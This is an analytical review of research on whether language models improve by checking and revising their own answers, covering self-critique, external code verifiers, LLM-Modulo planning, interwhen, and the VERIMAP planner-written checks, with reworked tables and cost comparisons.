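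This fits Li's suggestion that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, though the evidence is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and its interval overlaps both of the others. The split into shallow and deep errors is also doubtful, because the models classified their own mistakes.

The study sent only wrong answers back for revision, so it doesn't show whether self-correction would have helped overall. To cancel out its corrections, GPT-3.5 would have had to change 45 of its 332 right answers (14%) to wrong ones, while DeepSeek would have had to change only 5 of 470 (1%).

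### Which tasks suit self-checking

Self-checking works best when the check is a short routine that differs from the work of finding the answer. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the best example. A SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Checking an answer is much easier than finding one, because the model only has to find one true part in each clause.

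All five models in the study by Stav and colleagues improved on SAT. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. "Fixed" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "spoiled" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT fixed | SAT spoiled | HLE accuracy | HLE fixed | HLE spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
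| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5 → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5 → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models mostly changed answers that were wrong. On HLE, accuracy also rose, but four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose only because they had so few right answers to begin with. They seem to have answered the questions again from scratch rather than corrected their answers, and a loop that did this would sharply lower the accuracy of a predictor that started at 80%.

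The SAT result has two weaknesses as evidence for self-correction. First, the revision prompt described how to check the clauses one by one, while the initial prompt only asked for a solution that satisfied them all. Including the procedure in the initial prompt might have prevented some of the errors. Second, the study didn't compare self-correction with using the extra call for a fresh attempt. In practice, a few lines of code can check a SAT solution perfectly. Tests of self-critique on planning puzzles, whose answers code can also check, have been less favourable to the models.

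Most tasks fall between SAT and HLE. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning the tasks need. They then compared these ratings with the average gain from self-correction across models. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. Self-correction raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, 12.7 on calculations with times and dates, and 10.1 on counting objects. It lowered scores by 3.4 points on spotting sarcasm and 4.3 on recommending films.

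The link with reasoning may again come from the short-answer prompt, which would hurt performance most on tasks that need reasoning. This explanation is less convincing for the link with ease of verification, because the ratings for reasoning and ease of verification were largely unrelated. But writing out the steps may also help with easily checked tasks, such as counting and sorting words, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

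When no answer is clearly right, a model asked to revise its answer may replace it entirely. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another find certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and scored slightly higher after revising.

Self-correction can also help when the review prompt asks for something that the first prompt didn't. *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs* (2025) studied requests to make a text less or more toxic. It found that, in five open models, the prompt shifted the model's internal representation of the text in a direction associated with the requested style. The model only needs to follow a new instruction to do this, not find a mistake. A developer who knows beforehand that a text must be polite can put that in the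 first prompt.

In the parcel example, checking the date against the van timetable is more like SAT than HLE, because the evidence is in the prompt and the comparison is short. Predicting whether snow will close the road is more like HLE, because the model gains no knowledge by checking its answer.

### Fixing errors without finding them

A loop that repairs only rejected outputs depends on the model detecting its errors, which is a separate ability from fixing them. In Li's study, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its wrong answers but fixed 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. Claude 3 Haiku must have fixed many errors by solving the problem again, without detecting that the first solution was wrong. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) similarly reports that when models successfully removed a stereotype from an answer, they correctly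 recognised the stereotype only 63% to 67% of the time.

If the correction loop required Claude 3 Haiku to reject an answer before revising it, the model would reject only about one in ten wrong answers and could fix no more than that. Asking it to revise every answer would fix more errors, but would also risk making each correct answer wrong.

The label on a piece of text also affects whether a model points out an error in it. Chat systems label each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put the same wrong statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", under different labels and asked nine models to check the work. Across 30 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error when it appeared among the model's own thoughts, but did so 87% of the time when it appeared as a stored memory. The effect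 was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

Final answers didn't improve, because the models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong step. Relabelling is therefore more useful for a verifier, which has to point out errors, than for a model that revises its own answer. The main comparison used only wrong statements, so a developer would still have to check that the new label doesn't also make the model reject correct ones.

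Locating the error could limit the damage, since the model can then keep the part that was right. But in Li's study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed fewer errors (15.5% and 12.8%) when they received their own guesses about which step was wrong. The paper says such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from 5 to 8.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had more success with a stricter procedure called Thought-ICS:

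1. The model writes its reasoning one complete step at a time, with a marker after each step.
2. It judges whether the final answer is right. If so, the loop ends.
3. If not, it reads the numbered steps and names the first wrong one. If it can't find one, the loop ends and the answer stands.
4. Code deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

Step 3 protects right answers because the model has to back up a rejection with a specific fault. The deletion also removes the mistake from the model's input before it tries again, which may explain why this worked better than a hint.

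Samanta and colleagues tested Thought-ICS, a correction method in which a model writes its reasoning as separate steps, on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. When the researchers used an answer key to choose which answers to correct, accuracy rose by 20% to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Part of that gain came from writing separate steps, before any correction. Without the key, Thought-ICS still raised accuracy overall, while existing methods could make more correct answers wrong than they fixed.

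### Models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues' comparison of 37 models suggested that reasoning models already check their work while answering. These models' first answers therefore include some self-correction, so an experiment that adds a review prompt measures only the effect of a further check.

That further check probably has fewer easy mistakes to find and, because accuracy is higher, more right answers that it could make wrong. In CorrectBench, the extra methods left DeepSeek-V3 close to its starting score on most tests and made it slower. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro gained 1.4 points on the open questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, compared with 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. On HLE, Gemini Pro fixed 17 wrong answers but changed 15 right ones to wrong, a net gain of two questions.

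Liu and Meng found one of their largest gains from self-checking in o3-mini, a reasoning model, while GPT-5, which is newer and stronger, lost accuracy. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to whether it will benefit. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise argues that larger models and better problem-solvers are not automatically better at checking their own answers, and proposes training models in this skill.

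Few tests cover the newest reasoning models. The strongest models in the studies above are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Those newer models may spoil fewer correct answers when reviewing their work, or they may make so few fixable errors that the review is pointless. A useful test would separately count the wrong answers corrected and the correct answers made wrong, and include only readable answers. It would also let the comparison model use the same number of tokens on its first attempt.

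Agents differ because they can notice a mistake from its consequences. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and eventually reopened the airline's site. No person helped it, but the screen after each action gave it new information, which a model doesn't get from rereading its own answer.

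## With a reliable outside check, does the feedback help or only the extra attempts?

Both the feedback and the extra attempts can help, and how much each contributes depends on the task. On some puzzles, discarding wrong answers and asking the model again works as well as explaining each error, but on others, feedback that identifies a mistake the model can fix helps far more than the same number of fresh attempts.

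### Four puzzles and fifteen attempts

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, separated the effects by removing one part of the loop at a time. They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four puzzles:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible.
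- Blocksworld: list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same kind of problem with disguised names for the actions and objects.

In the self-critique version, GPT-4 judged its own answer and wrote a critique, and the next prompt contained every earlier answer with its critique. In three other versions, code checked the answer and never accepted a wrong one or rejected a right one. After a failure, one version reported only that the answer was wrong, another named the first error, and the third listed every error. In the resampling version, the code discarded wrong answers and GPT-4 received the original prompt again. The feedback loops stopped after 15 rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

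| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Code: "wrong" | Code: first error | Code: all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Extra attempts made little difference without a check. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of using code to pick a correct one, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, almost the same as for one attempt.

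Even with a perfect check, fresh attempts solved fewer graphs than the simple resampling formula predicts. If every graph had the same 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them. They solved 40%, so some graphs must have been much harder for GPT-4 than others.

### Why self-critique did so badly

In a separate test, GPT-4 judged a mix of right and wrong answers. The last column gives its discrimination, J, calculated from the two error rates.

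| Puzzle | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 6.5% (25 of 382) | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 0.66 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 0.02 |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, so its verdicts didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A typical critique of a colouring claimed that two points of the same colour were linked when they weren't. The loop therefore discarded right answers, continued until the retry limit and usually ended on a wrong one.

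The Game of 24 result is more surprising, because a J of 0.69 is fairly good. But only 5% of first answers were right, so at the measured error rates GPT-4 would accept about four right answers and ten wrong ones out of the first hundred. Its critiques also misled the next attempt. One gave (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53, as the correct expression.

The loop did much better on this puzzle when the prompt had GPT-4 reason step by step before giving its verdict as verifier. False acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%. The loop then solved 32% of the problems, close to the 38% it solved with code as the verifier, though GPT-4 wrote 17 times as many tokens when verifying. The same change wasn't enough for graph colouring, where GPT-4 still rejected 60% of valid answers and the loop solved none of the problems.

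### Where the error message mattered

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their table supports this for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, where all the versions with a code check scored within six points of one another at 15 attempts. With 100 problems, differences that small could easily be chance. On Game of 24, the versions with feedback scored eight to ten points higher than 15 fresh attempts, which could also be chance.

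Blocksworld is a clear exception. The model solved 87% of the problems when the feedback named the first error, compared with 60% with a bare rejection and 68% with 15 fresh attempts. The gaps of 27 and 19 points are too large to be due to chance. A bare rejection did no better than fresh attempts, so the benefit must have come from naming the error, not from seeing the earlier failures.

One likely reason is that a Blocksworld message identifies a fault the model can repair. If the fourth move fails because another block is on top, the first three moves may still be good, and the model can add a move that clears the block. Graph colouring errors are harder to repair, since recolouring a point to fix one link may break another. In Game of 24, the message gives the value of the expression but not what to change. In one run with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 received seven rejections, including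 "evaluates to 15 instead of 24", before it found a solution, although 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 works.

The structure of the task can't be the whole explanation, because Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure and naming the first error didn't improve results there. In that version, GPT-4 was told, for example, that the action "succumb" requires "pain object" to be true. It probably needed familiar words to turn an error message into a better plan.

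### What a fair comparison has to match

A fair comparison of repair and resampling gives both the same tasks, verifier and budget. Counting attempts is the simplest way to match budgets, but it favours repair when the prompt grows after each failure, because later attempts then use more tokens.

Suppose the original prompt has 800 tokens, an answer has 150 and the feedback has 50. If the loop keeps its whole history, then over 15 attempts the model reads

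15 × 800 + (0 + 1 + … + 14) × 200 = 33,000 tokens,

while 15 fresh attempts read 12,000. Models also charge more for writing than for reading. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the 15 repairs cost as much as 28 fresh attempts.

With these invented figures, the last column of the puzzle table, for 25 fresh attempts, is a fairer comparison than the column for 15. With 25 attempts, resampling matches or beats every kind of feedback on three puzzles, but on Blocksworld it still scores 15 points below repair when the code reports the first error. The comparison would favour repair more if the provider charged less for repeated text, or if the loop kept only the latest answer.

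Stechly and colleagues also compared repeated plain prompting with Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes and rates partial solutions, at roughly equal cost. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same Game of 24 problems at $0.74 per problem, about the price of 150 prompts with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 solved 70% with 150 plain prompts and a code check. This much simpler method cost less because plain prompts are cheaper than step-by-step ones.

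Models that reason at length may use far more compute to write an attempt than to read the prompt. Total tokens are then a better measure of compute than the number of calls, especially if feedback makes the next attempt shorter.

### LLM-Modulo on travel and calendar planning

The proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues to pair a model with a bank of outside critics has the name LLM-Modulo. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, built such a system and tested it on four kinds of scheduling:

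1. The model reads the request and writes a complete plan.
2. A format critic checks that code can read the plan. If not, the model tries again.
3. Other critics, also code, check the constraints, such as whether a flight exists or a hotel allows a short stay.
4. If every critic accepts, the system returns the plan.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the complaints into one message. The model receives it with the original request and its latest plan.

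The loop allowed ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of requests solved with a single attempt and then with the loop.

| Model | Travel itineraries (180) | Trips between cities (1,600) | Meetings with friends (1,000) | Calendar meetings (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
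| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 57.1 → 69.5 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every combination improved. The most striking gain was GPT-4o's rise from 3.4% to 40.0% on trips between cities, but the format critic could account for much of it. GPT-4o's first attempts there scored lower than those of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that many of them failed for a reason such as format.

These figures also compare one attempt with up to ten, so they don't isolate the value of feedback. The models always picked the most probable next token, so resampling would mostly have repeated the same plan. Further tests with GPT-4o-mini on scheduling meetings give some idea of how much feedback helps. The model did consistently worse when told only that its proposed time was wrong than when given the full list of conflicts, but it did about as well when given just the first conflict. The Blocksworld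 results show the same pattern. This is convenient for developers because code that stops at the first error is easier to write.

Trying more candidates also helped. When the prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for several meeting times at once and the system followed up on each, the score after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. But following up on every candidate can take many more calls, and the comparison didn't control for that.

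Code can also act on an error directly instead of describing it to the model. In one test on travel itineraries, the system deleted rejected hotels from the list in the prompt, such as one with a seven-night minimum when the traveller was staying for five. GPT-4o's score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. The model may ignore a message that a hotel is unsuitable, but it can't easily choose one that is no longer on the list.

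### What the guarantee covers

An LLM-Modulo system guarantees that any plan it returns satisfies its critics, but not that it will return one. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the first property, soundness, to the critics, and note that the second, completeness, depends on whether the model can produce a suitable candidate. With GPT-4o, about three-quarters of the travel requests still had no acceptable itinerary after ten rounds. On the 200 hardest trips, which covered ten cities, the loop raised the number GPT-4o planned successfully from zero to six and left GPT-4o-mini at zero.

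The guarantee also covers only what the critics check. In the meeting-friends task, the goal is to see as many people as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible. A plan to meet one friend could pass even if it were possible to meet five.

A critic can also reject valid answers. The calendar benchmark originally had one approved answer per request, although some requests had several valid ones, so a model could have used its ten rounds replacing meeting times that already worked. Gundawar and colleagues rewrote the check to accept every valid answer.

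### When the feedback is almost perfect

Even very good feedback doesn't fix every error. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the survey of agents, tried to give models the best feedback possible. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the right answer, the full worked solution if there was one, and all the earlier attempts. It then explained the error, and code removed the final answer from the explanation if it appeared there. The solver had up to ten rounds, and the loop stopped once it answered correctly.

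The five solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. They improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed down. On the AIME mathematics competition, the best solver finished 15 to 25 points below the score the team calculated for a model that used all the feedback. On GPQA's science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

The explanations still helped a lot. With them, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 46.7% when it learned only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% without. Both versions had the same number of rounds, so the difference came from the content of the feedback. This gain is probably close to the most an explanation could add, since a real verifier doesn't have the worked solution.

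Given only bare rejections, Maverick repeated rejected choices on some GPQA questions. Each question has four choices, so a model that never repeated a rejected choice would reach 100% by its fourth attempt, but Maverick was still wrong on 14% of the questions at the end. Jiang and colleagues also saw models return to the same one or two choices round after round on other multiple-choice tests.

To find out whether bad explanations were to blame, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the errors that Claude 3.7 never corrected. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and whether Claude used extended reasoning. On a sample, its labels matched those of human annotators 96% of the time.

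Making the solver's word choice more random barely helped. In a stricter method, the solver wrote 25 answers, code removed any the solver had already tried, and the system picked one of the rest at random. This raised scores more, but they stayed below the target. A developer can copy the useful part of this with little extra work by using code to block answers that the verifier has already rejected.

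Confidence seems to explain some of the resistance, though the evidence depends on how one measures it. The first version of *Feedback Friction*, from June 2025, used the average probability of the tokens in the first answer and found no link. The final version used semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to a question all mean the same thing. By this measure, the answers that resisted correction were the ones the model held with high confidence. The difference makes sense because token probabilities also depend on how an answer is worded. Resampling would struggle with the same questions, since the model keeps giving the same answer.

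### Feedback in the middle of the reasoning

A check can also intervene before the model commits to an answer. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a model's reasoning as the model writes it. While the model keeps writing, a second copy periodically extracts the current state, such as the moves made so far in a maze, and code checks it. If the code finds a violation, the system deletes everything after the point it checked, inserts an error message and lets the model continue. After five corrections, the system stops and returns "No solution".

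To measure the effect of the messages, Bhat and colleagues replayed saved runs of the model Qwen3-30B and made it answer immediately before or after a message. On four-choice maze questions, the messages raised the probability of the right choice by an average of 32.6 percentage points. The first message in a run had the largest effect, raising that probability from 0.40 to 0.88. On questions about the layout of a map, the average gain was only 7.9 points.

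This is good evidence that the model used the messages. It doesn't necessarily contradict *Feedback Friction*, which measured something different. *Feedback Friction* followed problems that models still got wrong after repeated explanations, whereas most of the messages in the maze test were the first the model had received. The models in *Feedback Friction* also improved most in the early rounds. The replay is limited because it forced an answer in the middle of the reasoning. Without the message, the model might have found the mistake itself a few lines later if allowed to continue.

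Bhat and colleagues also compared their system with resampling that used the same code to check only the final answer. Each method could make up to four full runs. Token figures are percentages of the tokens used in one ordinary run.

| Test | Resampling: right | Resampling: tokens | interwhen: right | interwhen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.8% | 100 | 97.9% | 133 |
| Map layout | 74.8% | 100 | 85.3% | 154 |
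| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 106 | 99.5% | 69 |
| Hard logic puzzles | 97.4% | 145 | 99.5% | 117 |
| Writing programs | 64.0% | 216 | 76.5% | 226 |
| Writing specifications | 33.3% | 270 | 42.3% | 279 |

In the first two rows, resampling used almost exactly as many tokens as a single run. The final check must therefore have accepted nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, so there was hardly any resampling. That means these rows don't really test feedback against fresh attempts. The gain there came from checking the steps as well as the answer.

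The comparison on writing programs is much better evidence, because the two methods used similar numbers of tokens and interwhen led by 12.5 points. With a limit of two runs instead of four, interwhen still got 73.5% right using 1.74 times as many tokens as an ordinary run, so it beat four rounds of resampling with fewer tokens. Even here, interwhen had two advantages, earlier checks and error messages. Testing a version that restarted from scratch at the first violation would show how much the messages add.

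*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) isolates the effect of feedback more cleanly by allowing exactly one revision with or without it. On responses with planted flaws, a large model fixed the problem in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. On more natural examples, the large model fixed 89% with feedback and 70% without, and the small one 53% and 26%. The study scored revisions on whether they addressed the issue named in the feedback, which favours revisions made with that feedback. Still, the small model gained more in both settings, presumably because it was worse at finding the problem by itself.

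### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proof checkers are among the strongest outside checks available. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines. A program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read in full.

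Like LLM-Modulo's guarantee, this one holds only for what was checked. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs don't cover other ways of calling the libraries or show that the libraries' results are correct.

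A finished proof is equally valid whether the model found it by reading the checker's error messages or by starting again many times, so the number of proofs doesn't measure how much the feedback contributed. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same libraries with the same token budget, once with the error messages and once with only a pass or fail result.

The project also shows a case where neither feedback nor fresh attempts can succeed. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. If a bug can crash a program, the statement that the program never crashes is false, and a sound checker will reject every proof of it. The loop can succeed only after a person or the model fixes the code.

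## What do planning and checking add in pipelines that use tools?

Adding checks usually makes a planned pipeline more accurate, but the pipeline still doesn't always beat one strong model working alone with the same tools. Splitting a task into steps introduces new errors, and part of the checks' benefit comes from correcting those errors. Checks work best when code can test a step's result, and worst when a tool returns a wrong value that looks normal.

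### A planner that writes its own checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, a different team from ReWOO's, describe VERIMAP, in which the planner writes a separate set of checks for every step:

1. The planner, GPT-4.1, splits the task into steps and names the inputs and outputs of each. It also writes the step's checks, either as short Python tests or as criteria in plain language.
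2. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out each step with tools. It sees the step's instructions and the earlier results it needs, but not the whole task.
3. Code runs the Python tests, and GPT-4o-mini judges the plain-language criteria. If one check fails, the step fails.
4. GPT-4o-mini tries again after reading its last output and the reason for the failure, up to three attempts in total.
5. After a third failure, the planner reads its old plan and a record of the failed step, and writes a new plan. The run starts again from the first step. By default, a task gets up to five plans.

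In the parcel example, the planner might write a Python check that the van's date is not in the past and a plain-language check that the van serves the customer's area. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, the planner wrote about 14 Python checks and 2 plain-language ones per task. On MultiHopRAG, whose questions require facts from several news articles, it wrote about 7 plain-language checks and hardly any Python ones.

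The limits are the same as in the earlier example loop, but the printed pseudocode doesn't enforce the limit on plans. After each new plan, it jumps back to before the line that sets the plan count to zero, so the count never reaches five. The real program presumably counts correctly.

On one competition problem, VERIMAP's Python check caught an error that a generic verifier missed. The problem asks for which x the equation (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 fails for every value of a. GPT-4o-mini solved for a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as the answer. The generic verifier accepted this answer because both values make the denominator zero. VERIMAP's check substituted each value into the original equation and found that x = −2 satisfies it for every a. On the next attempt, GPT-4o-mini gave the right answer, 2.

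### What each part contributed

The table gives the percentage of tasks each system got right. Every system with a plan used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o-mini for the rest. The generic verifier uses GPT-4o-mini to judge each step against that step's instructions. Olympiads is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
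| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Generic verifier, no replanning | 73.2 | 86.5 | 28.4 | 82.0 | 23.6 |
| Generic verifier, replanning | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VERIMAP, no replanning | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |
| VERIMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

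Planning without checking often lowered accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 90.0% on school arithmetic (GSM8K) alone, but 57.2% when it followed GPT-4.1's plans. Adding the generic verifier raised the score by 25 points, which recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

Even without replanning, planner-written checks beat the generic verifier by 2.2 to 8.4 points on all five tests. Some of that gain may come from VERIMAP's named inputs and outputs, which the other systems lacked. Replanning then added 9.5 points on BigCodeBench-Hard and 9.2 on Olympiads with planner-written checks, but zero and 5.4 with the generic verifier. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier almost never triggered a new plan, so replanning had little chance to help.

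The versions without replanning probably still allowed retries within a step, since the generic verifier raised the GSM8K score by 25 points. This isn't entirely clear, though. According to the appendix, a failed check in these versions triggers no "re-execution", which would mean that the checks had no effect.

VERIMAP's lead over GPT-4.1 alone is less impressive than its lead over the other planned systems. On BigCodeBench-Hard, which has only 74 test tasks, VERIMAP solves 30 (40.5%) and GPT-4.1 solves 27 (36.5%). On Olympiads, VERIMAP leads by two problems out of 500. Its lead on MultiHopRAG is clear, at nearly ten points, but the generic verifier achieves almost all of that gain. The HumanEval score is uncertain because the exact figure, 93.92%, matches 139 of 148 tasks but no whole number of the full 164. If the other 16 runs crashed and should count as failures, the score would be 85%,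 below GPT-4.1 alone.

### Did the systems get the same compute?

On BigCodeBench-Hard, VERIMAP averaged 1.85 plans and 2.28 retries, while the system with a generic verifier averaged 1.07 plans and 1.11 retries. Both had the same caps, so this difference does not exactly make the comparison unfair. The generic system stopped early because its verifier accepted bad work. On MultiHopRAG, VERIMAP used slightly fewer plans and retries than the generic system and scored slightly higher.

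The comparison with GPT-4.1 alone is harder to defend, because that agent got one run per task. VERIMAP generally cost more, even though a cheap model did most of its work. Xu and colleagues put the increase at around a tenth of a cent per task, which is large for tasks that cost between a tenth of a cent and a few cents. They didn't test GPT-4.1 with the same budget spent on several fresh attempts and planner-written tests to choose among them, so we can't tell how much of VERIMAP's lead comes from its design and how much from extra attempts.

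### What the checks let through

Xu and colleagues report each verifier's errors as a share of all tasks. The following table shows those figures divided by the numbers of wrong and right final answers. It leaves out HumanEval, where the error figures don't fit the reported accuracy.

| Test | Wrong answers accepted: VERIMAP | Wrong answers accepted: generic | Right answers rejected: VERIMAP | Right answers rejected: generic |
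|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 39% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Olympiads | 94% | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| GSM8K | 100% | 98% | under 1% | 2% |
| MultiHopRAG | 97% | 84% | 6% | 18% |

A loop that retries until its verifier accepts an answer will mostly end with accepted answers, right or wrong, so these figures are not the verifiers' error rates on a first attempt. But the table does show that a higher retry cap would have done little for Olympiads, where 94% of VERIMAP's wrong answers had passed every check, which ended the loop.

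VERIMAP's checks have the opposite problem on BigCodeBench-Hard. They rejected 16 of its 30 right answers, and the 40.5% score counts those 16 as successes. A user who received only accepted programs would get 31, of which 14 (45%) work. The generic system would give the same user all 74 programs, with more that work (21) but a lower success rate (28%).

Such rejections are likely because a single failed check fails the step. If a task has 17 checks and each independently has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a good result, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the checks different weights, but did not test this.

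### When one agent does better

VERIMAP's results depended heavily on the planner and the task:

| Planner and test | Planner's model alone | Generic verifier | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MultiHopRAG | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| o3, MultiHopRAG | 31.8% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, MultiHopRAG | 84.4% | 79.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1, Olympiads | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |
| o3, Olympiads | 58.6% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
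| Claude Sonnet 4, Olympiads | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions on its own, but only 64.6% when it planned for VERIMAP. GPT-4o-mini did the searching in VERIMAP, which must explain part of the drop. But it also did the searching in the generic verifier's system, which scored 79.0%, so about 14 of the 20 lost points must have another cause. The planner-written checks are a likely one, because the planner has to write them before any search and a check may require something that the articles don't contain. VReAct's model judges made a similar mistake when they rejected plans that couldn't guarantee what a search would find.

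*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) describes a plan verifier whose prompt should prevent this kind of rejection. The verifier approves any plan that could plausibly work and asks for a revision only if it finds a concrete defect that a different plan would fix.

On Olympiads, VERIMAP with o3 beat o3 alone by 9.8 points, or 49 problems, too many to be chance. Python checks suit mathematics much better than they suit news articles. Xu and colleagues also mention a gain of 34.2 points over Claude Sonnet 4, but that is the gap between VERIMAP planned by o3 and Claude alone. With Claude in both, the gain is 13.5 points.

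Training the planner didn't clearly help. After Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 300 pairs of better and worse plans, VERIMAP's score rose from 41.2% to 44.9% on Olympiads but fell from 78.2% to 64.8% on MultiHopRAG.

### A trained verifier for a frozen planner

Another option is to leave the planner frozen and train only the verifier. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graph neural network, which takes points and links as input. The points are the plan's tool calls, and the links show which calls follow or depend on others.

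For each link, the network receives several measurements. One is the share of the next tool's input types that the previous tool supplies:

compatibility = |outputs of the first tool ∩ inputs of the second| / |inputs of the second|

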